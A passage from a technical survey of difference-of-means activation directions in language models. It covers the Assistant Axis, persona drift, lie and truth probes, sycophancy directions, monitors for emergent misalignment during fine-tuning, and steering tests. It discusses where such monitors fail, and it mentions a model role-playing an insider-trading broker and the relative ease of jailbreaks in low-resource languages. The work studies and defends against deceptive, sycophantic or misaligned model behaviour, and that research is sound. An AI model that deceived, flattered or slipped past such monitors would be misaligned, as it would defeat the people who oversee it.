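On the first axis, which runs from honest answers to lies, fiction is closer to honest answers than to lies. On the second, which runs from refusals to lies, fiction is far beyond lies, and honest answers are on the lies side of the midpoint. Both sets of scores are correct, and they differ because the axes have different negative classes. A label like "deception axis" is therefore incomplete unless it also names the negative class.

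*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) measured how much this choice matters for personality traits. For each of 388 traits, it built up to five directions, each from responses given in the role of one character rated high on the trait and another rated low. The median correlation was 0.595 between directions for the same trait and 0.003 between directions for different traits. The directions clearly reflect the trait in part, but each also contains a lot that is specific to its two characters.

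Averaging the directions from several pairs reduces the part specific to each pair. Suppose each direction is the sum of a part shared by all five pairs and an unrelated part of its own. If the correlation between directions is 0.595, a single direction would correlate with the shared part at 0.77, and the average of all five would correlate with it at 0.94.

#### When to use a plane

Three class means define a plane unless they fall on one line. In the table, the mean for fiction is 3 units from the line through the means for honest answers and lies, which are only 4 units apart. Fiction's score on the first axis therefore leaves out most of what distinguishes it.

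A second axis can be made from the third group's mean by subtracting m, removing the part that lies along δ, and scaling the rest to length 1. Plotting each example's scores on both axes then shows whether the third group lies between the other two or off to one side.

Sampling error alone can move a third group's mean off the line through the other two means, making a second axis seem necessary. With 100 examples per group and 4,096 coordinates, each with variance 1, errors in the three means would typically put the third group 7.8 units off the line even if its true mean were at the midpoint. To check for this, researchers should compute both axes from half of each group and test whether the other half of the third group also scores away from zero on the second axis.

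A plane also suits two properties that can occur together. Abdurahman and colleagues' two threat axes could show no threat, symbolic threat, realistic threat and both as four corners, which a single axis can't do. But axes from separate contrasts needn't be at right angles. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, an activation that moves one unit along the symbolic axis also scores half a unit higher on the realistic axis.

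### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues compared hundreds of groups at once. They worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, such as reviewer, gamer, oracle and hive, and to write five system prompts for each. In every role, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered the same 240 questions, including one on how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model produced 1,200 responses per role and another 1,200 in its ordinary manner, with a neutral system prompt or none.

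GPT-4.1-mini classified each response as full role-play, partial role-play in which the model still identified as an AI, or no role-play. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately, and kept a role only if it had at least ten responses of one kind. One role could therefore supply two averages, or "role vectors", and each model had between 377 and 463 of them.

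#### The first principal component

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to roles such as reviewer and evaluator. The roles fell in almost the same order in each model, with correlations above 0.92.

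The analysis used only the role vectors, but the models' ordinary responses fell close to one end of the first component. Their average was 3% of the way in from the edge of the roles' range, compared with 27–50% from the nearer edge on the next nine components. This is good evidence that the main difference among the roles has something to do with being the usual assistant, because nothing in the analysis required the ordinary responses to fall at an end.

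Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means, subtracting the average of all the full role-play vectors from the average activation for ordinary responses. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in every model. That is a close match in a space with thousands of dimensions, but at 0.71 about half of the axis's squared length lies outside the first component.

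The difference of means is recommended for other models because the first principal component may not have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, that component didn't clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and ordinary responses weren't at one end of it.

The negative mean here depends on the particular list of characters used. If the list had more accountants and fewer ghosts, the negative mean would probably be closer to the assistant's, and the axis would point in a somewhat different direction. A low score means that a response resembles the average character on this list more than it resembles the assistant, but it doesn't show which character the model is playing.

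#### How well the scores predicted harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether a low score in one turn predicted harmful behaviour in the next. They paired each of the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. Openings that scored further from the assistant end were followed by harmful replies more often, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. The score therefore accounted for 15–27% of the variation in the rate of harmful replies.

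The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful replies, which shows why the correlation isn't higher. Openings with high scores, near the assistant end, very rarely led to harmful replies, but a low score could mean either an angel or a demon. A second axis that separated those two would probably help predict harmful replies.

All 2,750 openings came from only 275 roles, so most of the correlation could reflect differences between roles. If so, a lower score within one role might not predict anything.

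Lu and colleagues also suspect that the roles they used miss some dimensions of persona, and that a straight line doesn't capture everything about the assistant. They acknowledge that none of the three models was a frontier model, and that none used step-by-step reasoning in these experiments.

### The same axis in other languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and tended to be higher for languages with more text on the web.

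Noise explains little of the difference. Two separate runs in English had a cosine similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had 0.886. If the errors in the two languages are independent, dividing the similarity between languages, 0.378, by √(0.969 × 0.886) gives a noise-corrected estimate of only 0.41. The translations are a more serious concern, because GPT-5.6 Sol produced them and no human checked them.

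The zero point didn't transfer to other languages either. Yoo and colleagues scored ordinary responses in each language on the English axis and compared the scores with a threshold from the earlier study, which was close to the average score of ordinary English responses. English scored above the threshold and all 30 other languages scored below it. A monitor with this threshold would flag Qwen's normal behaviour in every language except English.

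Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's ordinary state is closer to role-play in languages with less training text, which would fit other evidence that jailbreaking is easier in such languages. But a language could also shift all of the model's activations along the English axis, whether or not the model is playing a role. Scoring role-played responses in each language on the English axis would help distinguish these explanations. A uniform shift can't fully explain the results, since the ordinary and role-played averages were also closer together in languages with less text on the web.

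Chinese is an exception to the pattern. Its axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the English one, even though the web has a lot of Chinese text. But the distance between its ordinary and role-played averages was the largest of all 31 languages. Qwen's developer is Chinese, so the model's training in Chinese may have differed in amount or kind.

When conditions shift the zero point, comparing two groups within each condition is safer than comparing single positions. *The Pain Axis* (2026) scored harm and the other speaker's suffering on the same axis and reports the gap between the two scores for a range of speaking characters. The gap was 1.29 when the speaker had the model's own name, 1.27 for a talking teapot and 0.55 in fiction. Any shift that a character causes in both scores cancels in the gap, so such a shift can't explain the lower value for fiction.

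### Following a conversation turn by turn

To follow scores over time, Lu and colleagues averaged the model's activations over each of its replies and projected each average onto the Assistant Axis. Another language model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. They repeated this with three different models as the user.

The scores stayed mostly within the assistant's usual range in conversations about coding or writing. They fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was broadly similar whichever model played the user, although real users might behave differently.

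Each point on these curves is an average over all conversations that lasted at least that many turns. A gradual fall could therefore come from many conversations each changing a little, a growing number changing abruptly, or higher-scoring conversations ending earlier. Plotting individual conversations would distinguish these cases, as would recomputing the curve with only the conversations that reached the last turn.

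The models seem to have responded mainly to what the user had just written, although Lu and colleagues call the fall in scores "persona drift", which suggests that it builds up over time. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variance in the score of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how much the score changed from the previous reply. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept scores high, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience lowered them.

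A user's latest message depends on the earlier replies in the conversation. To isolate the effect of the history, a researcher could end different conversations with the same final message and compare the scores of the replies to it.

Scores can also recover. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. The scores began low, then rose as the user asked for ordinary explanations about investing. Qwen had consistently provided unethical information earlier, but once the scores were back in the assistant's range, it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of its sampled replies.

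Stable scores over 15 turns don't rule out changes in much longer conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations after long coding sessions and found persona drift across model families, though the amount varied a lot. The drift was mostly in how the models described their identity and in their style. This doesn't directly contradict the stable coding scores, because *ContextEcho* measured behaviour instead of activations and used longer sessions. But anyone who wants to use the axis to monitor coding agents would need to test it on sessions of that length.

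### Scores before a reply

A score from the last token of the prompt is available before the model writes anything, so a monitor could use it to prevent a bad reply. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) computes this score and one averaged over the finished reply, for sycophantic, evil and dishonest traits. The prompt score is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it can at best predict how often that prompt leads to the behaviour.

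Chen and colleagues' persona vectors are an obvious choice for this kind of monitoring, but a high correlation between persona scores and later behaviour can be misleading if some test prompts call for the trait and others forbid it.

Suppose a test uses equal numbers of prompts that discourage sycophancy, don't mention it, and encourage it. The three types have mean κ scores of −1, 0 and 1, and a judge gives the replies mean ratings of 10, 50 and 90 out of 100. Within each type, the κ scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the ratings have a standard deviation of 15, and the two are uncorrelated. The correlation over all the prompts is still 0.82.

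Such a monitor would detect an instruction to be sycophantic, but it couldn't predict which ordinary conversations will lead to flattery, since they contain no such instruction. Reporting the correlation within each type of prompt, which is 0 here, would make the problem obvious.

### Shifts during fine-tuning

Researchers can also use a fixed axis to track how further training changes a model. They compute δ before training, then run the same neutral prompts through the model at intervals and measure how far the average score has moved. Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to monitor, predict and reduce such changes. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach with several traits at once.

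Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. To study it, researchers built difference-of-means directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. At regular points during training, they averaged the activations from 115 neutral prompts, projected the average onto each direction and subtracted the projection's starting value. They also had GPT-4o judge the models' answers to measure how often the answers were misaligned.

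One combination of the seven traits accounted for 78.6% of the variation in these shifts between training runs. It mostly represented lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking. But two Llama runs shifted by nearly the same amount along this combination, about 0.49, while 4.0% of the answers were misaligned in one and 29.2% in the other. In Llama and Gemma, harmless training on maths problems moved the models in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far.

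The seven shifts together were much more informative. Nghiem and colleagues trained monitors to predict a model's rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts, using four training datasets, and tested them on three others. They counted a model as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

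The test's 468 cases were snapshots from only 36 training runs, and snapshots from the same run tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence than 468 independent cases would. The 24 dangerous runs came from two datasets, one of risky financial advice and one of subtle misinformation. Other kinds of training can also change how far the scores move. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all of a model's weights instead of training a small set of added ones, the shift reached its full size within 10 steps, so its size no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed. They conclude that a monitor may need recalibrating for a new model or training method.

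## Finding out which property the scores follow

A direction can separate held-out data perfectly and still measure the wrong property, because held-out examples usually have the same confounds as the training examples. If nearly every lie in a dataset is also improbable text, a direction for improbable text will separate lies from honest answers in both the training and held-out data. To find out which property the scores follow, researchers need examples or calculations that distinguish the two.

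### Crossing the behaviour with a suspected confound

The most direct test is a two-by-two design, with texts for all four combinations of the behaviour and the confound. For example, an axis might be built from true statements with probable wording and false statements with improbable wording. The table gives invented mean κ scores on this axis for new statements of all four kinds.

| | Probable wording | Improbable wording |
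|---|---|---|
| True | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| False | 0.4 | −1.0 |

Truth raises κ by 0.6 whether the wording is probable or improbable, while probable wording raises it by 1.4. The axis therefore tracks probability more than truth. The original data had only probable truths and improbable falsehoods, whose κ values differ by 2, so it was impossible to tell from them how much of the difference came from each property.

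The effect of truth could also differ between the columns. If it were 1.2 for probable wording and 0 for improbable wording, the average would still be 0.6, but the scores would depend on truth only when the wording was probable. All four means are therefore worth reporting.

When all four kinds of text are hard to collect, the two in which the properties conflict are the most useful. Here, improbable truths average −0.4 and probable falsehoods 0.4, so the axis tends to rank falsehoods above truths and its AUROC falls below 0.5. This reversal is much stronger evidence of a confound than an AUROC near 0.5, which could just mean that the direction doesn't work on the new texts.

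Von Klinski and colleagues built three test sets of this kind for lie detectors:

- **Probability.** The prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. This makes a wrong answer to the next question more probable than the right one.
- **A character's belief.** The system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so. A false answer then agrees with the character's belief.
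- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, is in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, follows the formatting instruction.

Each of eight existing linear probes failed on at least one of the three sets. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction, passed all three. But its designers already knew what had misled the others, so a confound that nobody had considered would be a harder test.

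Passing such a test also depends on how much each property varies in the test texts. In the invented example, halving the difference in probability would reduce its effect from 1.4 to about 0.7, almost the same as the effect of truth. A pass therefore means that truth had a larger effect than one confound in one set of texts.

### Length and text probability

Some checks need no new texts. A researcher can correlate the scores with each text's length and with its log probability, which is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Longer texts nearly always have a lower sum, so it is worth correlating the scores with the average per token too.

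These correlations should be computed within each label. If lies are longer than honest answers, length will correlate with the scores across the whole dataset even if the axis tracks only lying. A strong correlation among the honest answers alone is harder to explain that way.

However, a weak correlation within each label doesn't rule out the confound. If every lie is about 50 words long and every honest answer about 20, length hardly varies within either group, so the correlation can be weak even if the scores follow length. A regression that predicts the score from the label, length and probability together has the same problem. It can also overcorrect, because a model may write more when it lies, and removing the effect of length would then remove part of the effect of lying.

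A better test is to reverse the confound in the data used to compute the direction. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) did this for text probability. Models usually give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, and some linguists argue that this reflects which sentences are likely rather than any knowledge of grammar. Li and Kim looked for a difference-of-means direction between the two kinds of sentence in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

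They computed a direction from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 datasets, each built around a particular grammatical contrast. They counted a dataset as a success when the direction was significantly more accurate than directions computed from shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13% in the smallest model to 94% in Qwen3-14B.

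To test whether the scores followed probability, they computed the direction from grammatical sentences in the least probable fifth of their data and ungrammatical ones in the most probable fifth. A direction that tracked only probability would then have pointed the wrong way on ordinary test sentences. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and it rose in some. Exaggerating the usual correlation between grammaticality and probability made equally little difference.

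This is good evidence against sentence probability as the explanation. But the direction might track how unexpected individual words are, since a sentence made of common words can be probable overall and still contain one very unexpected word. The separation was also modest, with successful directions classifying about 67% of English sentences correctly in the five models with the strongest results.

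Li and Kim used another control that would suit other behaviours. In many of their ungrammatical sentences, the error occurs at an identifiable word. When they computed directions one token before that word, they found no difference beyond noise between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, although the wording of the two groups could already differ. They did find a difference at the word itself. A lie in a long answer often has an identifiable starting point too, and an axis that separates honest from dishonest answers before that point is probably measuring something other than lying.

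### Removing the confound's direction

If the confound has a direction φ of its own, computed from a separate dataset, the researcher can subtract the part of δ that lies along it:

δ′ = δ − (δ·φ/‖φ‖²)φ

Removing the part of δ = (3, 4) that lies along φ = (2, 0) leaves δ′ = (0, 4). Scoring with δ′ gives the same result as removing the part along φ from the activations and scoring with δ. If the groups still separate on held-out data, the part along φ wasn't needed to separate them.

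Li and Kim used this method to distinguish grammaticality from acceptability, which is how natural a sentence sounds. An implausible sentence can be grammatical and still sound odd. They computed directions from 26 datasets on other properties, including plausibility, factual truth and how easily a reader can picture the sentence. Removing the average of these directions, or the single one most similar to the grammaticality direction, hardly changed the results.

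As a control for that result, Li and Kim tested whether removing one direction out of thousands can matter at all. They removed the average of 26 directions computed from other grammatical contrasts, and accuracy fell to chance, which shows that the method can destroy the signal when it removes the right direction.

They also crossed grammaticality with plausibility. Directions computed from plausible sentences were only about 1 percentage point less accurate, on average, at classifying implausible ones. But the two properties weren't completely separate. Grammaticality directions succeeded in about 11% of tests on other properties, compared with 56% of tests on other grammatical datasets.

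A fall in accuracy after removing φ is harder to interpret, because if the dataset used to compute φ is confounded with the behaviour, removing φ also removes part of the behaviour. If accuracy does not fall, the confound may still remain in a second direction or in a nonlinear form.

### How similar two directions should be

If two datasets about lying share no texts, templates or prompts, they are unlikely to share all their confounds. The directions computed from them should be similar if both directions track lying. Cosine similarity is the usual measure, but noise alone can make it low.

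In the earlier example, with 4,096 dimensions and a true shift of 3 standard deviations, 100 examples per group give δ a squared length of about 91, of which 9 comes from the true shift and 82 from noise. Two independent estimates of the same direction share only the true shift, so their cosine similarity is about 9/91, or 0.10. It rises to 0.64 with 1,600 examples per group and 0.88 with 6,400. A similarity of 0.10 between two estimated lying directions could therefore mean that the true directions are nearly unrelated, or that they are identical and the datasets are small.

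The comparison needs a baseline, which is the similarity between two fits of the same direction. The researcher splits each dataset in half, keeping related texts together, and computes a direction from each half. If r₁ and r₂ are the similarities between halves for the two datasets, then

similarity without noise ≈ observed similarity / √(r₁r₂).

The observed similarity should also come from half-datasets, so all the directions are equally noisy. If both baselines are 0.64 and the observed similarity is 0.45, the corrected value is about 0.70. This is the same correction as for the Assistant Axis in English and Swahili.

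Noise can also raise the cosine similarity between two directions if they share examples. Suppose researchers compute one direction from lies and honest answers and another from refusals and the same honest answers. With equal group sizes, half of the noise in each direction comes from the shared honest answers. Even if there were no real differences between the three groups, the two directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Using different honest answers for each direction prevents this.

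### Logical validity and plausibility

People and language models are both more likely to accept an argument when its conclusion is plausible. For example, "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. Bertolazzi and colleagues asked whether models accept such arguments because their directions for validity and plausibility are similar. They studied ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

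The plausibility direction comes from the same method as the validity direction described earlier, applied to a separate task in which the model judged 1,056 conclusions on their own as true or false. The comparison between the two directions covers only layers where adding or subtracting a direction reversed more than 75% of the model's answers.

To interpret the similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 between validity and plausibility reported earlier, they compared validity with two unrelated properties: whether a request was harmless, and whether one word named a broader category than another, as "dogs" does for "labradors". Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13. The category task used the same nouns as the syllogisms, so shared vocabulary can't explain the much higher similarity to plausibility.

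The answer words might explain part of the similarity. The model was about to output "valid" in one task and "true" in the other, and these words are closer in meaning than "valid" and "harmless" are. The comparison also used late layers, where activations partly encode the next word. One could test this by having the model answer with arbitrary letters and swapping their meanings for half the questions. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't report the similarity between two fits of the same direction, so it isn't clear how far 0.6 is from complete overlap.

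#### The link to the models' errors

They call the bias the content effect and measured it as the average of two differences in accuracy. For valid arguments, the difference is the model's accuracy with plausible conclusions minus its accuracy with implausible ones. For invalid arguments, the subtraction is reversed. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, the differences were 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, so its content effect was 0.348 on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that plausibility fully determines the verdict.

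Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the bias tended to be larger when the two directions were more similar. Each increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity went with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect (95% interval 0.01 to 0.10). The association is statistically significant but imprecise, and the 57 combinations came from only ten models.

A model with similar directions can still avoid the error. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect to 0.096, although the directions stayed about as similar as before. So most of that improvement came from something other than a change in the angle between them.

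#### Trying to separate them

Finally, Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to make the models less biased. They subtracted a model's average activation during the plausibility task from its average during the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity. For Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2%.

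For Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. Reported accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but the paper gives the same 96.7% for this model with step-by-step reasoning, so the figure may be a copying error. The researchers also chose the layer based on its accuracy and content effect, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

Bertolazzi and colleagues describe this as disentangling validity from plausibility. But adding the same vector to every activation shifts all the scores on an axis equally and doesn't change the angle between the two directions at that layer. A simpler explanation is that the added vector made the later layers process the input more like a validity question. The intervention is a promising way to reduce the bias, but it is weaker evidence that the similarity between the directions causes the bias.

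### When truth needs two directions

Sometimes a direction fails on new data because the property takes up more than one dimension. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed this to explain why directions computed from plain statements had failed on negated ones. They modelled the activation for a statement about topic i as

activation ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μᵢ is the topic's average activation, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G, a general truth direction, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The vector t_P points from false to true for plain statements but from true to false for negated ones.

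Under this model, the difference of means is 2(t_G + t_P) for plain statements alone. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements, t_P cancels, which is why Marks and Tegmark's training on opposites helped.

In Llama 3 8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across both plain and negated statements. A direction computed only from plain statements separated those well but didn't accurately separate negated ones. Bürger and colleagues then averaged the activations for each topic and truth value, which removes most other variation. The first two principal components explained more than 60% of the remaining variance, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. Adding German statements and statements containing "and" or "or" didn't reveal a clear third dimension.

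The second dimension, t_P, may represent whether the things named in the statement go together, like the association between Beijing and China discussed earlier, rather than part of truth itself. This is because the product τp is +1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. If so, truth needs only one direction, but the researcher still has to measure the second to avoid confusing the two.

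Bürger and colleagues claimed only that the space has at least two dimensions. After they removed both directions, true and false statements about cities could still be separated linearly, but the new direction that separated them failed on other topics. Each topic seems to have its own features that correlate with truth, which is a reason to use several topics, with equal numbers of statements from each.

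They also tested detectors on 104 clear lies and truthful replies from role-play scenarios, such as one where an estate agent hides a termite problem. A detector using t_G, with a threshold that depended on whether the statement was negated, was 94% accurate. The plain difference of means reached 90.5% and logistic regression 79%. All three were trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so balancing the data gave the difference of means most of the benefit.

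### Truth directions in other models and tasks

The strength of t_P seems to depend on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe, including a difference of means, on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B.

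Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, which is a low bar. In the two-direction model, a difference of means from plain statements gives true negated statements a higher average score than false ones whenever the general direction, t_G, is longer than t_P. The results therefore suggest that t_G becomes stronger relative to t_P in more capable models, but t_P could still be large in all of them.

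Bao and colleagues then trained probes on plain and negated statements together and applied them to other tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes generalised to statements joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on three topics. They also did better than chance on multiple-choice exam questions, trivia, and questions about a supplied passage. They generally ranked answers to the exam questions better than probes trained on those questions.

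These tests rule out a direction that depends on sentence templates, but Bao and colleagues didn't control for text probability. When they repeated one test on a model with random weights, the probes' AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. This shows that the separation depends on training, but models also learn which texts are probable in training, so the test doesn't rule out text probability as the explanation.

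In another test, which comes closer, they put five worked examples before each exam question. Making three of the five wrong hardly changed the probes' performance. This would be evidence that the probes weren't tracking probability if the wrong examples made wrong answers more probable. But Bao and colleagues didn't report whether the probabilities changed, as von Klinski and colleagues' probability test requires. Bao and colleagues also suggest that their probes may capture what people widely believe, which overlaps with what is true.

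*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem, that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. The study also computed a direction between false claims that people in a past era believed and false claims that they didn't, and this direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. So the truth scores probably don't just follow what a character from that era would endorse, but they could still follow likelihood, which this comparison can't rule out.

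### When one label covers several behaviours

Many studies compute a single direction for sycophancy, although the word can mean agreeing with a user's mistake or flattering the user. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent these behaviours separately. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

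If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that repeats the 5 shows sycophantic agreement. If the user says 6, repeating it is genuine agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues also added praise such as "You are brilliant" to some replies, whether or not the user was right. They computed separate difference-of-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers but only 0.07 by layer 25. The similarity rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to both was below 0.2 at every layer. In later layers, removing the directions for one behaviour reduced that behaviour's AUROC to about chance but had little effect on the others.

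This is good evidence that praise and agreement are different properties in these models. If both came from a single sycophancy feature, both directions should have contained it.

The evidence for two separate kinds of agreement is weaker. Suppose the model represents only whether a reply agrees, which moves activations by a, and whether it is correct, which moves them by c at right angles to a. If all four combinations are equally common, the sycophantic direction is proportional to a − c and the genuine one to a + c. Their cosine similarity is

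(‖a‖² − ‖c‖²)/(‖a‖² + ‖c‖²).

This is 0.99 when c is 7% as long as a, and 0.07 when c is 93% as long. A model that gradually computes whether the reply is correct would produce the same pattern without any special representation of sycophantic agreement.

The same account could explain the steering results. Adding the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0. Adding a − c pushes the model towards agreeing and towards being wrong. Both effects favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement hardly changes. Whether or not this account is correct, the model distinguishes sycophantic from genuine agreement, and a single agreement score would not show the difference.

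A direction computed from a mixture of praise and sycophantic agreement can still work for steering. If the separate directions for praise and agreement are at right angles and equally long, an equal mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Vennemeyer and colleagues use Belrose's theorem to explain why steering along the mixed direction can increase both behaviours. But a correct answer full of flattery could get the same score on that direction as a blunt agreement with a false claim. Plotting the two properties on separate axes avoids this.

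Finding separate directions doesn't settle how people should use the word "sycophantic". *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats praise as an explicit form of a general tendency to flatter and affirm users, and notes that experts disagree about which other behaviours count as sycophantic. Someone could accept that view and still want a separate score for each behaviour, since reducing one may leave the others unchanged.

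### Using an imperfect axis

An axis that mixes truth with a confound can still be useful for a specific task. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each trivia question from Llama 3.1 8B, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. They then kept only the 80.3% that a truth probe classified as true, and 64.1% of those were correct, which means the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones.

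This experiment used a support vector machine, another linear classifier, but the argument applies equally to a difference of means. Someone who wants fewer wrong trivia answers may not care whether the probe tracks truth, common belief or text probability, but it should matter to them whether a simpler method works as well, such as keeping the answers the model assigns the highest probability. Bao and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

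If the probe relies on text probability, it could work well on ordinary trivia but fail on prompts that make false answers likely. Testing the axis on the texts where it will be used, and again when those texts change, is a reasonable substitute for knowing exactly what it measures.

Using only the part of the score that has passed a test can also help. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* derived its truth probes from plain text but applied them to chats. In a check on statements with known truth values, the chat format shifted the zero point but not the direction, so the study reports gaps between groups instead of absolute scores.

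A new use of the same scores needs its own test. Rejecting the lowest-scoring fifth of answers is fairly low-risk, because most answers pass whichever property the axis tracks. Picking the highest-scoring answer out of 1,000 is much riskier. If probability affects the score more than truth does, as in the invented table at the start of this section, that answer could easily be very probable but false.

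## Testing whether the direction affects behaviour

A model can carry information it doesn't use, because later layers respond to some directions in the residual stream far more than to others. Conversely, pushing activations along a direction can change behaviour even if texts with and without the behaviour have the same average score on that direction.

Suppose activations have three coordinates, and a larger first coordinate makes a behaviour more likely. The second coordinate also rises with the behaviour, three times as much as the first, but has no effect on later layers. The difference of means is then δ = (1, 3, 0). The table compares δ with three other directions, all scaled to length 1.

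| Direction | Gap between the groups' mean scores | Change in the first coordinate from a one-unit push |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 0), which is δ | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| (3, −1, 0) | 0 | 0.95 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The direction (0, 1, 0) is nearly as good as δ for scoring texts but useless for steering. The direction (3, −1, 0) steers three times as strongly as δ, although the groups have the same mean score on it. The four combinations support different conclusions:

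| | Changes behaviour | Doesn't change behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the groups | The direction carries information about the label, and the model responds to it. A confound can do both. | The direction may work as a monitor. The model may not use it, or the test may have missed the right layer, token or strength. |
| Doesn't separate the groups | The direction can control the behaviour but doesn't measure it. | Little, since the property may lie along another direction. |

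Refusal is the best-known case of a direction that both distinguishes behavioural categories and affects behaviour. According to *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests influences whether chat models refuse. However, Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so the direction needs to be named carefully.

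A failure to steer doesn't establish that the direction has no effect on behaviour, because the model may also store the property along a second direction, or later layers may have received the information from a layer before the edit.

### Adding, removing and comparing

The usual test is to add αu to the activations at one layer as the model generates text, where u is the unit-length direction and α is the strength. If the direction controls the behaviour, a positive α should make the behaviour more common and a negative α should make it rarer.

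Adding a multiple of u to the activations shows that the model can respond to the change, but it may move activations outside their normal range. Removing the component along u tests whether the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it. The simplest way to do this is to replace each activation x with x − (x·u)u, which sets its raw projection onto u to zero.

Zero isn't a neutral value, however. In the four-example calculation earlier, the class means had raw projections of 1.4 and 6.4. Setting every projection to zero would put all activations at κ = −1.56, beyond the negative mean, which would push them strongly towards the negative class. Using x − ((x − m)·u)u instead puts every activation at the midpoint, which removes only their differences along the axis.

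Both tests need a comparison with random directions of equal length, because a large enough push in any direction changes something. The probability that δ would have a larger effect than all of 100 random directions by chance is 1 in 101. Directions of equal length can still disturb the model by different amounts, so a stricter comparison matches them by how much they change the model's predictions on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

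An experiment on output format in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* shows why researchers should test several strengths and check output quality. Gemma 2 2B always wraps JSON in code-block markers unless the prompt forbids it. The researchers subtracted the model's output weights for the code-block marker from those for an opening brace, then added the resulting direction at layers 20 to 25. Every answer kept its markers at strengths below 2.5, and none did above 3.5.

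Someone who tried only a strength of 2 would have concluded that the direction had no effect. The answers to the 32 arithmetic questions remained correct and in valid JSON, which rules out broken text as the reason the markers vanished. None of 100 random directions of the same length removed the markers, nor did any of 10 directions built from unrelated word pairs.

Poor output quality can distort the main measure. When the researchers steered Gemma too strongly in a different experiment, it repeated the word "Paris" over and over. Anyone counting refusals would record such an output as a non-refusal, although it gives no evidence about the model's willingness to answer.

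### Perfect detection with failed steering

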